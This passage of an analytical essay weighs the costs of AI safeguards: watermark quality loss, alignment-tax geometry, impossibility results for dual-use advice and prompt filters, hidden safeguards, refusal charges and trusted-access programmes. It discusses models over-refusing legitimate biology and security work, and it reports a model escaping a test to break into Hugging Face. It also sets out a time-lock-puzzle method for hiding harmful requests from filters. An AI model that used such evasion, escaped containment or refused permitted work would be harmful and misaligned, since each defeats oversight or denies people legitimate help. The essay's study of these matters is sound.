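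Temperature explains very little of the difference between the studies' results, since they all used similar values. It does affect how strong a watermark has to be. At a lower temperature, the most likely next word becomes even more likely, which leaves fewer close choices that a watermark can influence. A tester who wants 99% detection then has to distort the probabilities more.

Ye and colleagues could settle the question by repeating their test with 20 or more keys, skipping repeated contexts, and adding a second unwatermarked run as a control. If the watermark is distortion-free, the average loss should then disappear. A loss under one key would still matter to users of a service that kept that key for months, although the provider could fix it by changing the key.

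### Reducing the damage

The first remedy in Ye and colleagues' table uses software to find the names, dates and numbers in the passage, and exempts those tokens from the watermark. Because fewer tokens carry the mark, the researchers strengthened it elsewhere to keep detection at 90%. The loss from the green list still fell from 12.9 to 2.4 points. The second remedy, which increases the model's attention to the facts in the passage, reduced the loss to 0.9 points. The two together slowed the model by only about 1%.

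This only works when the facts are in the prompt. If someone asks about a drug without supplying a document, the software has no list of facts to protect. SWEET instead leaves the tokens the model predicts most confidently unwatermarked, but it lost more correct answers than the plain green list, partly because models often predict the names and numbers that matter with low confidence.

Skipping repeated contexts is simpler. The software records which short runs of tokens it has already used in an answer and samples normally when one comes up again. This extends the guarantee from single tokens to the whole answer, but weakens the mark in repetitive text. In Sander and colleagues' tests, it cut the variation between keys on HumanEval from 2.4 points to 0.7. It would not remove the bias from schemes that change the odds, such as the green list.

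For reasoning models, the provider can watermark only the final answer. Rieff and colleagues tested this on four models with a strong green-list watermark. Watermarking the reasoning as well as the answer made the output 36 to 69% longer, as models went back over conclusions they had already reached, and lowered exam accuracy by 1.5 to 17.5 points. Watermarking only the answer changed the length by at most 4% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Most users never see the reasoning, so they lose nothing if it is unmarked. The provider may still want to watermark it, since the mark can reveal that a competitor has trained a model on the reasoning.

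None of these remedies helps with open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can leave the watermark out of the sampling software. GaussMark instead puts the mark in the model's weights by adding a secret pattern of random noise to some of them. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, show that more noise makes the mark easier to detect but can also change the model's text more. Their method trains the model further to strengthen the mark while keeping its text close to good human writing or to the output of a stronger model. They report that the mark is almost as detectable as sampling watermarks at similar text quality, which suggests that part of GaussMark's loss of quality came from its method and was avoidable.

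## Is the tradeoff fundamental?

A distortion-free watermark doesn't make outputs worse for users on average, but it also doesn't have to distinguish good uses from bad ones. Most other safeguards do, and two papers from 2026 analyze mathematically whether that makes some loss to legitimate users unavoidable. One treats safety and capability as directions inside a model and calculates how far they conflict. The other treats advice from an AI as part of a game between an attacker and a defender.

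A fairly small part of what legitimate users lose today is unavoidable, mainly on dual-use questions when the service can't tell who is asking. Better engineering could still prevent most of the rest.

### Safety and capability as directions

A model's activations at any one layer are a list of numbers, and a list of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. A change to the activations therefore has a length and a direction. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that safety has its own direction in this space and that each capability, such as arithmetic, has one too. The theory uses these quantities:

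- v is the safety direction and c is a capability direction, both of length 1.
- δ is the average change that safety training makes to the activations.
- B is the budget, the greatest length δ can have. It stands for the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour during training.
- ΔS = v·δ is the gain in safety, and ΔC = c·δ is the change in capability. Each measures how far δ goes in that direction.

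If α is the angle between v and c, the greatest possible gain in safety for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

This follows from splitting δ into two parts. The part along c has length ΔC and contributes ΔC cos α to safety. The rest of the budget, √(B² − ΔC²), can go at right angles to c, where it doesn't change the capability and adds to safety in proportion to sin α.

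Suppose the two directions are 120 degrees apart, so that cos α is −0.5 and sin α is about 0.87. A developer who wants as much safety as possible spends the whole budget along v, which gains B of safety and loses 0.5B of capability. A developer who won't accept any loss sets ΔC to 0 and still gains 0.87B of safety. The whole loss of capability therefore pays for the last 13% of the safety. Accepting half the loss, 0.25B, gives 0.96B of safety. The developer could even gain 0.5B of both, although the directions point partly against each other. (These are distances in the space of activations, so losing 0.5B doesn't mean losing half of a skill.)

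Null-space training, which Niu and colleagues used to teach refusals, aims for the setting where ΔC is 0.

### A tax rate without a sign

Young defines the tax rate for one capability as τ = (v·c)², which equals cos² α. The table shows this rate at five angles.

| Angle between safety and capability | Capability change at maximum safety | Safety gained with capability held fixed | Tax rate τ |
|---|---|---|---|
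| 0° | +B | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5B | 0.87B | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5B | 0.87B | 0.25 |
| 180° | −B | 0 | 1 |

Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the rate τ is the same at 60 and 120 degrees. Maximising safety lowers capability at 120 degrees and raises it by the same amount at 60 degrees. At zero degrees, the frontier equation becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The hard case is therefore 180 degrees, although Young places it near zero and says that any gain in safety there lowers capability by almost as much. Young recognises elsewhere in the paper that the tax can be negative, but a high τ can mean either a large conflict or a large shared benefit.

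The rate correctly gives the safety available when capability is held exactly fixed, B√(1 − τ). But at 60 degrees, no developer would want to hold capability fixed.

The missing sign matters in practice because Young suggests calculating tax rates before training to predict which skills will suffer. Suppose a model has 24 capabilities, all at right angles, each with a tax rate of 0.01. The rates add up to 0.24, so protecting all 24 capabilities leaves 0.87B of safety. If safety training would improve half of them, the developer only needs to protect the other 12, which leaves 0.94B. The unsquared value, v·c, would identify those 12.

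Young also argues that holding a capability fixed can ease a conflict between two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. This is true only when gains are measured against the most that is still possible under the restriction, because a restriction can't make new combinations of absolute gains possible.

### Inherent and incidental overlap

Some overlap between safety and a capability comes from the tasks themselves, so it would remain in a model of any size. Young's main example is persuasive writing, where judging what readers believe and choosing an emotional framing are useful for both honest persuasion and manipulation. Advanced chemistry is another, because the same knowledge can be used to make useful compounds and dangerous ones.

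Other overlap exists only because the model is too small. Three lines drawn on a sheet of paper can't all be at right angles to one another, but three edges at the corner of a room can. A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some unrelated features have to share directions. If the features are otherwise arranged at random, Young shows that the combined tax rate is about

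τ₀ + m/d,

where τ₀ is the inherent part, m is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety and d is the number of dimensions. With τ₀ = 0.04 and m = 400, a model with 4,000 dimensions has a rate of 0.14, and one with 16,000 has a rate of 0.065. If the larger model also had four times as many unrelated capabilities, its rate would stay at 0.14. Random overlaps should also be positive about as often as negative, so safety training would improve roughly half of these capabilities, and the formula counts those gains as tax.

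To separate the two kinds of overlap, Young proposes training models of increasing size and measuring the tax on each task. The overlap is incidental if the tax shrinks as models grow, and inherent if it levels off above zero. Young predicts that the tax will shrink for arithmetic and translation but level off for persuasive writing and chemistry.

Existing results don't amount to this test:

- *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which training on human feedback lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. This fits a shrinking tax, but the finding concerns general performance and doesn't separate tasks like chemistry from tasks like translation.
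- In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), models of different sizes ended up forgetting about equally well, and the larger ones were better at what they were supposed to keep. They may simply have been better to begin with.
- *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares refusals of sensitive and harmless questions about 16 countries' cultures. Across 17 models, the excess refusal of sensitive questions had a correlation of only 0.17 with model size. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.6. In two model families, the excess grew with each further stage of training, so the training method seems to matter more than size.

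Even if the tax levelled off as models grew, that wouldn't prove that the loss was inherent. Young attributes inherent overlap both to what a task requires and to which things occur together in the training data, and developers can change the data. For example, a learned link between the word "exploit" and refusals could persist in models of every size until someone added harmless examples of the word to the data.

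### Overlap from the training method

How a developer trains a model can also create overlap. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-weight models on the same Wikipedia text. They varied how much of each model's training used selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues' method of steering biology into reserved weights, from none to all of it. They kept the reserved weights because they wanted only to separate biology from other subjects inside the model. They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model.

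Under two of the three methods, the models that kept biology most separate lost about a quarter as much performance on subjects such as history and geography as the ordinary model did at an equal amount of forgetting. Under the third, they lost about three-quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, which are closer to biology, two of the methods showed the same pattern and RMU's results were unclear.

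The models were the same size and trained on the same data, so neither the tasks nor a shortage of dimensions can explain the difference. Some of the damage from unlearning therefore comes from how models are trained. But Wybitul and colleagues measured each loss from the model's own starting point, which leaves out any loss the masking had already caused. Masking did cause such a loss in Shilov and colleagues' models.

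### The same geometry in unlearning

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out exactly when a small step of unlearning must damage the knowledge a model should keep. They compare two gradients, the directions in which changing the weights would most increase the model's loss on the forget set and on the retain set. Let φ be the angle between them. Let q be the amount of forgetting the developer demands from the step, as a fraction of the most that a step of that size could achieve. Their condition then amounts to this: damage is unavoidable if φ is less than 90 degrees and

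sin φ < q.

When the forget and retain gradients are 60 degrees apart, sin φ is 0.87, so a developer can avoid damaging the retain set unless the step has to achieve more than 87% of the possible forgetting. This is the same as Young's 120-degree case, because protecting the retain set means moving against its gradient. If the developer needs only half of the possible forgetting, damage is unavoidable only when the gradients are within 30 degrees of each other. If the forget and retain sets are identical, φ is zero and any forgetting does damage.

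Forgetting more slowly therefore makes it easier to spare other knowledge at each step, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a whole training run. Chen and colleagues point out that the two goals can become harder to reconcile after several steps. Their condition also uses the average loss on the retain set, which could stay level even if the model forgot virology.

### Where the straight lines fail

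Young's equations describe changes small enough that doubling one doubles its effects. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) examines a related technique, steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as it runs. Alignment rose in proportion to the vector's length, but helpfulness fell in proportion to its square, so doubling the length would double the benefit and quadruple the damage. If safety training behaves similarly, even a change at right angles to every capability will cause some loss, though a small change will cause very little.

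There may also be more than one safety direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal occupies a cone of up to five dimensions, and that any direction within the cone makes the model refuse. Young's frontier allows for several safety directions, although the scaling result is simplest with one. If several directions work equally well, a developer can choose the one that conflicts least with capability, so the loss could be smaller than a single-direction calculation suggests.

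Choosing among different refusal directions doesn't seem to help with wrongful refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart. Yet strengthening any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, much like lowering a classifier's threshold, and the tradeoff was almost the same for every direction.

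To refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones, a model has to respond differently to the two kinds. Young's δ is an average over all requests, so the theory can't describe that improvement. The theory is about lost skill, and it explains little about cases where a model could answer a chemist's question but refuses.

### Advice that an attacker can also use

The theorem in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) does apply to the chemist. The paper begins with a small example. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy, but when the user claimed to expect a coworker to do this to them, it listed the likely tactics, with examples. A bully could get the same list by claiming to be the target. The researchers ask whether an AI could give a different answer that helps the target but not the bully.

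They model this as a game in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. The AI can work out the best plan for either side, but the players can't always do so themselves. They prove that no AI can meet all three of these conditions:

1. **Maximal help.** In every game of this kind, the advice lets the defender work out her best plan.
2. **Less than maximal harm.** In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker work out his.
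3. **The same advice for everyone.** The AI can't tell the two apart, so both can get the advice and everything needed to understand it.

A small case shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a defender has $3 million of goods in one warehouse, $1 million in another and a single guard. A thief picks one warehouse each night and takes everything if it is unguarded. The AI advises her to guard the larger warehouse three nights in four, at random. The thief can then work out his own best plan:

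- Against her plan, both warehouses are worth the same to him on average: a quarter of $3 million or three-quarters of $1 million, which is $0.75 million either way. His best plan can therefore use both.
- He should mix them so that the guard's position makes no difference. If he attacks the larger warehouse a fraction x of the time, he averages (1 − x) × $1 million when she guards it and x × $3 million when she doesn't. These are equal when x = 1/4.

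An attacker who knows the defender's plan can find his own by solving equations. A simple game may need only one, and a game with thousands of options needs thousands, but computers can solve them quickly by splitting the work among many processors. Computer scientists conjecture that finding either side's best plan from scratch can't be sped up this way, so knowing the defender's plan gives the attacker a shortcut. The proof assumes that the attacker can do any calculation the defender can, and that the game has no exact ties of a certain kind, which almost no games have.

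Mattsson and colleagues give another example in which the advice reveals a fact. A defender has to divide guards of different strengths between two targets, and with many guards it is hard to tell whether their strength can be split exactly evenly. If it can, her best plan uses an even split two-thirds of the time. An attacker who sees the published plan therefore learns that an even split exists, and he should attack one target two-thirds of the time instead of half.

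An AI can meet any two of the conditions. It can publish the plan, give it only to the defender or say nothing.

### The treasure game

The players in the theorem lack computing power, but Mattsson and colleagues also consider players who lack information. In one example, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and both players choose where to look. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise they each get half.

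Without advice, each player gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it and the attacker finds it half the time, so her average rises to three-quarters. If the AI tells both, both go to the right place and her average is back to half, so public advice doesn't help her in this game, however good it is.

The AI can sometimes do better by choosing what to reveal. In another game there are four equally likely situations. Only the defender's move affects the result in the first two, and only the attacker's does in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, each side wins half the time. If it instead hides which of the last two situations it is, the defender still wins every time in the first two, and she also wins half the time in the last two because the attacker has to guess. This raises her overall win rate from a half to three-quarters.

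Some real knowledge works like this. Instructions for installing a security update, for example, are most useful to the person who runs the computer. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code partly for a similar reason. But finding the best selection is difficult. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that, even in a restricted class of security games, it is computationally hard to calculate how much the defender can gain from well-chosen public messages.

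### What the theorem assumes

Mattsson and colleagues use games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because help and harm have exact meanings in such games. Most requests to a chatbot don't involve this kind of contest. Someone who asks how to kill weeds has no opponent, and the answer gives nobody an advantage over her, so the theorem doesn't justify refusing to answer.

Other kinds of games aren't necessarily easier. In one of the paper's examples, a defender is either strong or weak, and an AI acting in her interest publicly confirms when she is strong, so attackers treat its silence as a sign of weakness. Her average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

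Harm in the theorem also means only that the attacker can work out his best plan. The defender isn't necessarily worse off for asking. If she guards the larger warehouse three nights in four, she loses at most $0.75 million on average, whatever the thief knows. The theorem rules out help that only she can use, but help that the thief can use too may still be well worth giving. In biology, the people at risk are mostly outside the conversation, and whether to answer depends on how likely and serious the harm to them is, which this game doesn't include.

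The assumption that advice is public roughly holds for chatbots, even though they answer in private, because an attacker can usually get the same answer by asking the same question. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the service needs evidence about the user that an attacker can't easily fake, such as a verified identity. Mattsson and colleagues also suggest follow-up questions that a genuine target of bullying could answer easily. An attacker could invent answers, so this helps only if lying convincingly takes more effort than the advice is worth to them.

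The assumption that the attacker is at least as able as the defender is easier to doubt. Many people who want to do harm know much less than a specialist. A short answer that a toxicologist can use may be no help to someone without her training or laboratory, so a service might answer experts' questions but leave out the basic steps. That wouldn't stop an attacker with equal skill, or one who could ask another AI to explain the answer.

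The theorem also concerns exact best plans in every game. An AI that gave slightly imperfect advice, or withheld it in a few games, would not meet the first condition, and the theorem doesn't show how much harm either change would prevent.

### Limits on external filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that screen prompts before they reach the model. It proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

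The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. For example, start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can get there in one step, because a rule about remainders reduces the whole calculation to 2⁴. With a number too large to factor, only the person who made the puzzle can take the shortcut. The attack works as follows:

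1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its answer as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random numbers.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally picks its words with random numbers. The attacker uses the disguised request instead, and the result reads like any other harmless prompt.
3. The model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

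The filter can't solve the puzzle in the time available, so it can't distinguish prompts with hidden requests from the harmless prompts they imitate, and it blocks both at practically the same rate. If it stops 95% of the hidden requests, it also blocks about 95% of those harmless prompts.

Filtering the model's answers doesn't guarantee protection either. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof requires harm that is very hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, whereas recipes for known poisons are easier to spot.

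Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, but they argue that contrived attacks in cryptography have often become real ones. Their results are a good reason not to promise that an external filter using much less compute than the model will stop every attack. They don't imply that such a filter must block any particular share of ordinary chemistry questions.

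The theorem about prompts also doesn't cover a safeguard that reads the model's activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's January 2026 system. If the model decrypts a harmful request, the probe might detect it, though nobody has proved that it would.

### Which losses are unavoidable

Under Young's theory, a loss of skill is unavoidable only when a capability points partly against safety and the developer wants more safety than the frontier allows with that capability held fixed. Nobody has yet shown which real capabilities, if any, are in that position at every model size. Some large losses are clearly avoidable, since null-space training preserved Qwen's score in competition mathematics while another method halved it for similar protection.

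Mattsson and colleagues' theorem supports the stronger conclusion that when attackers can pose as defenders and use the answer to a dual-use question equally well, a service has to accept some harm, withhold some help or find out more about who is asking. This applies to the waterworks engineer's question about chlorine and to some virologists' questions.

Services can still make far fewer mistakes, so the theorem doesn't justify today's refusal rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on BioTIER between May and July, which would have been impossible if the service had already been on the frontier.

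Ball and colleagues' result mainly concerns how much computation a filter needs. For the models in their proof, a prompt filter guaranteed to catch hidden requests without blocking ordinary ones would have to run for nearly as long as the model. Developers can keep reducing the computation classifiers need and improving their accuracy on the requests people actually send, as Anthropic has, but they have to give up that guarantee.

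## Who bears the cost, and who should

Under the strictest current safeguards, biologists and security engineers bear most of the loss, although the protection is meant for everyone. Developers can shift part of this loss by paying for more precise classifiers, raising prices slightly or asking professionals to prove who they are, and they have done some of each. But Anthropic also charges for some refused requests, and the programmes for professionals exclude many people who have good reasons to ask.

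### Where each arrangement puts the burden

| Arrangement | Who bears most of it | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release until the filter is precise | The developer and all its customers | Sales, and weeks or months of use |
| Build a better classifier | The developer, then customers through the price | Research time and computing |
| Refuse a whole field | Honest users in that field | Answers, and time spent looking elsewhere |
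| Send the field to a fallback | Honest users in that field | Quality, mostly on hard work |
| Vet professionals | Applicants, and people who can't qualify | Time and privacy, or access |
| Drop the safeguard | Victims of misuse | Anything from money to their lives |

The public also loses when a safeguard delays or prevents useful work. If a filter slows a vaccine team, patients wait longer. If it stops an engineer from fixing a flaw, the software's users stay exposed. These losses are hard to count because the patients and users never see the refusal.

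Spreading the burden over all customers can make each customer's share very small. Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers increase computing by roughly 1%, so a customer with a $1,000 bill would pay at most about $10 more. A virologist who loses one answer in twenty would probably pay much more than that to get those answers back.

### A limit that users could not see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card described a safeguard for requests about developing the most advanced language models. The safeguard would "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go openly to Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal.

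Anthropic had a serious argument for hiding the safeguard. An attacker can probe a visible safeguard by sending many versions of a request and noting which get through, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

A hidden false positive can do far more damage than a visible one. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request, use another model or complain, but an engineer who gets deliberately weakened code without being told may conclude that her idea doesn't work and abandon it. Suppose a visible filter wrongly stops 50 requests and each refusal wastes ten minutes. Users lose about 8 hours in total. If a hidden filter wrongly weakens only 5 answers, but each ruins an eight-hour workday, they lose 40 hours.

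Secrecy also affects people whose requests never trigger the safeguard, since anyone working in the field has to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or the effect of the safeguard. Outsiders can't check a claim of "very few false positives" when the people affected don't know it happened to them. Mentioning the policy in a long technical report does not solve this, because users still need to know which answers to distrust.

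Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. Anthropic has kept it for a narrow set of tasks, including building the infrastructure to train a model on many machines and designing AI chips. A restriction on building advanced models may also protect the company from competitors, which is another reason to show users when it applies.

### Charging for a refusal

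Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, and Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests. If a biology classifier stops a request to Fable 5.1 before the model has written anything, the customer still pays. The same rule covers frontier model development and distillation (using a model's answers to copy its abilities into another model). Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories have the lowest false-positive rates. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests refused at the same stage.

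Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens. A biologist who attaches a 20,000-token paper therefore pays 20 cents for a refusal, or $10 for 50 refusals. An attacker testing 500-token prompts pays half a cent each, or $50 for 10,000 attempts. Charging for refusals may discourage careless mass probing, but it would hardly deter the well-resourced groups that Anthropic says it worries about, and honest users who work with long documents pay more per refusal than attackers who send short prompts.

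The low false-positive rate can also understate how often legitimate users are refused, because Anthropic doesn't count intended blocks as false positives. A vaccine researcher can therefore pay for a refusal that isn't counted as a mistake. Anthropic could waive the charge for each account's first few dozen refusals a month, which would spare most honest users and still make probing from a single account more expensive.

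Other charges depend on when the block happens. If the service cuts off an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already written. If a fallback model then answers, the customer also pays that model's price, minus a credit for part of the cost of processing the input again.

### What professionals have to hand over

Trusted access gives the provider evidence about the user that a prompt lacks, which is one way around Mattsson and colleagues' theorem. Anthropic and OpenAI both have trusted-access tiers for cybersecurity.

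| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on their own systems, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
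| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack tests, vulnerability research |

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants must describe their security work, and most must let Anthropic retain their data. To get Red Team Access without accreditation or similar proof, a small testing firm must be at least a year old, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report.

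Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team decisions take longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government. Approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on the applicant's own systems, so a security firm needs a second approval before it can serve clients. Even after approval, users may see some refusals of work that their tier allows.

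The privacy loss depends partly on who holds the documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the identity-checking company Persona keeps the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the check also produces a template of the user's facial geometry. If that template leaks, the user can't easily change their face the way they could change a password.

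Access also depends on location. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the US government to include others, some of them abroad. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives criteria instead of a list of countries. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI also says Daybreak isn't available in every region.

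OpenAI asks individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, and warns that users who lose every sign-in method and recovery key may lose their accounts permanently. These rules make it harder for an attacker to take over a vetted account, but the vetting has gone wrong. OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue users because of its own technical error, apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant reported being rejected after passing the ID check, and support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. The same person had passed Anthropic's check immediately.

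Approval may also change very little. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, that each arrangement completed:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Daybreak Blue removes the external filters, but the model still refuses because of its training. The test is harsh for Blue, which OpenAI intends for more routine defence. But individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher who needs to write an exploit gains almost nothing from being vetted. OpenAI also keeps its standard safeguards in place for Blue users on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

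Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could spend them only on the weaker Opus models.

OpenAI has two access routes for biology research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models and asks an organisation to confirm that it has controls against misuse by staff and a named person who monitors access. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and if it breaks the terms, it must cover OpenAI's liability to others. The other route is to GPT-Rosalind, a family of life sciences models. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reported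 that these were at first only for US companies. OpenAI opened them to eligible organisations worldwide in June, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* still limits a separate plan for academic labs to US universities. A small lab elsewhere has to go through an institutional agreement.

### Defenders' complaints and the move to open models

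In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, complained that defenders face a "safety penalty" that attackers don't. Its main example is a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud model refused to help. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed their response. Talos points out that most organisations lack the expertise to make that switch during an emergency.

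The complaint that attackers can simply use open models is reasonable, but its strength depends on how good those models are. Talos argues that they have closed most of the gap in reasoning with closed models. If so, safeguards on closed models prevent little harm, and a prepared defender loses little by switching to an open one. If the gap is still wide, the safeguards hinder attackers more, but each refusal also hinders defenders more. Talos gives no measurement of the gap or of how often defenders are refused, though it advises security teams to start recording their own refusal rates.

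Vetting may not remove the cost to legitimate users, as a smaller case shows. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a product engineer's account of asking Claude Code, in November, to look for security flaws in his own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He objected to showing a passport and waiting days for permission to protect his own service, and fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3 instead.

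Some of his objections exaggerate how strict the terms are, since Anthropic aimed to answer applications for verification within two days and lets some organisations keep their exemption from data retention. But Anthropic says nobody needs verification to review code or patch known issues. If his account is right, the block was a mistake under Anthropic's own rules, and telling him to apply for verification would make him do paperwork because the classifier made an error.

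Several security researchers describe similar choices in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, says limits change almost daily, even inside the vetted programmes, which pushes serious researchers towards models such as GLM. Chris Anley of NCC Group says exploiting a bug can be a key step in confirming that it is real and needs fixing. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense also prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities, but he does so to keep a valuable flaw from leaking through a cloud service, so he would probably keep using them even if cloud models never refused a request.

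Some users move to open models, at least for tasks that closed ones refuse. The evidence for this is individual accounts, mostly from people with strong views on the subject, and it doesn't show how common the move is or how many users leave closed models altogether. Talos suggests software that detects refusals and reroutes the requests to a model the defender controls. Companies that install it could publish how many requests it reroutes, which would be much better evidence.

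### Three principles for dividing the burden

One principle is that whoever creates a risk should pay for containing it. A developer that releases a model capable of helping with weapons creates a new danger, profits from the release and knows more about the model than anyone else. If it also had to cover the losses from wrongful refusals, for example by refunding users and paying for quick reviews, it would have a strong reason to make its filters precise. Attackers create the risk too, but nobody can make them pay. The main difficulty is that a developer could avoid the expense by refusing to serve biologists, since they are a small part of its market.

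Another principle, familiar from accident law, is that each task should fall to whoever can do it most cheaply. Suppose a service handles a million requests at 10 cents each, of which 10,000 come from virologists. A better classifier, which only the developer can provide, would add 1% to the price and cut wrongful refusals in virology from 5% to 1%. It would prevent 400 refusals for $1,000, or $2.50 each, which is cheap if a refusal wastes ten minutes of a scientist's time.

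Only the user can prove who she is. If an application takes three hours, it makes up for that time once it has prevented 18 refusals that would each have taken ten minutes. A virologist who sends 2,000 requests a year and has 5% of them refused would save up to 17 hours a year, so she should apply. An engineer who is refused twice a year should not have to. The weakness of choosing whichever solution takes the least total effort is that it may put all the work on people who have done nothing wrong.

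The third principle is that no honest group should carry a burden for everyone. When a government takes land for a road, it pays the owner, even if the road is worth building. By the same reasoning, if everyone is safer because virologists can't use the best model, everyone should share the expense. A developer could use part of what all customers pay to fund faster reviews and free help with applications. It is harder to compensate people for lost access, because credits for a weaker model don't replace the answers that only the stronger one could give. The principle also can't mean burdening everyone equally for its own sake, since refusing cooks as often as chemists would help nobody.

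The three principles conflict less in practice than they seem to. None of them supports charging an honest researcher for a refusal or hiding a loss from the person who suffers it. They are also reasonably compatible on vetting if applicants supply only the evidence that nobody else has, the developer pays for its own mistakes and delays, and customers as a whole pay for the rest. Current programmes fall short mostly on delays, appeals and access for individuals.

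### Competition and a duty on every provider

A developer that accepts this division may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million without a safeguard. The table shows one company's earnings, in millions of dollars, depending on what both do.

| | Rival uses the safeguard | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Company uses the safeguard** | 98 | 90 |
| **Company doesn't** | 110 | 100 |

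Each company earns more without the safeguard whatever its rival does, so both are likely to drop it. If each unprotected model also does $30 million of harm to other people, the companies' combined earnings minus that harm fall from $196 million with both safeguards to $200 million − $60 million = $140 million with neither. This is the competitive side of the safety tax that Ouyang and colleagues warned about.

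Companies have some reason to keep safeguards, because they may lose customers or face lawsuits after a disaster. Complaints also give developers a reason to improve their filters, and Anthropic presented the more precise safeguards on Fable 5.1 partly as a response to customers. But a company can also reduce complaints by weakening protection, and customers can't easily tell whether a filter has improved or weakened.

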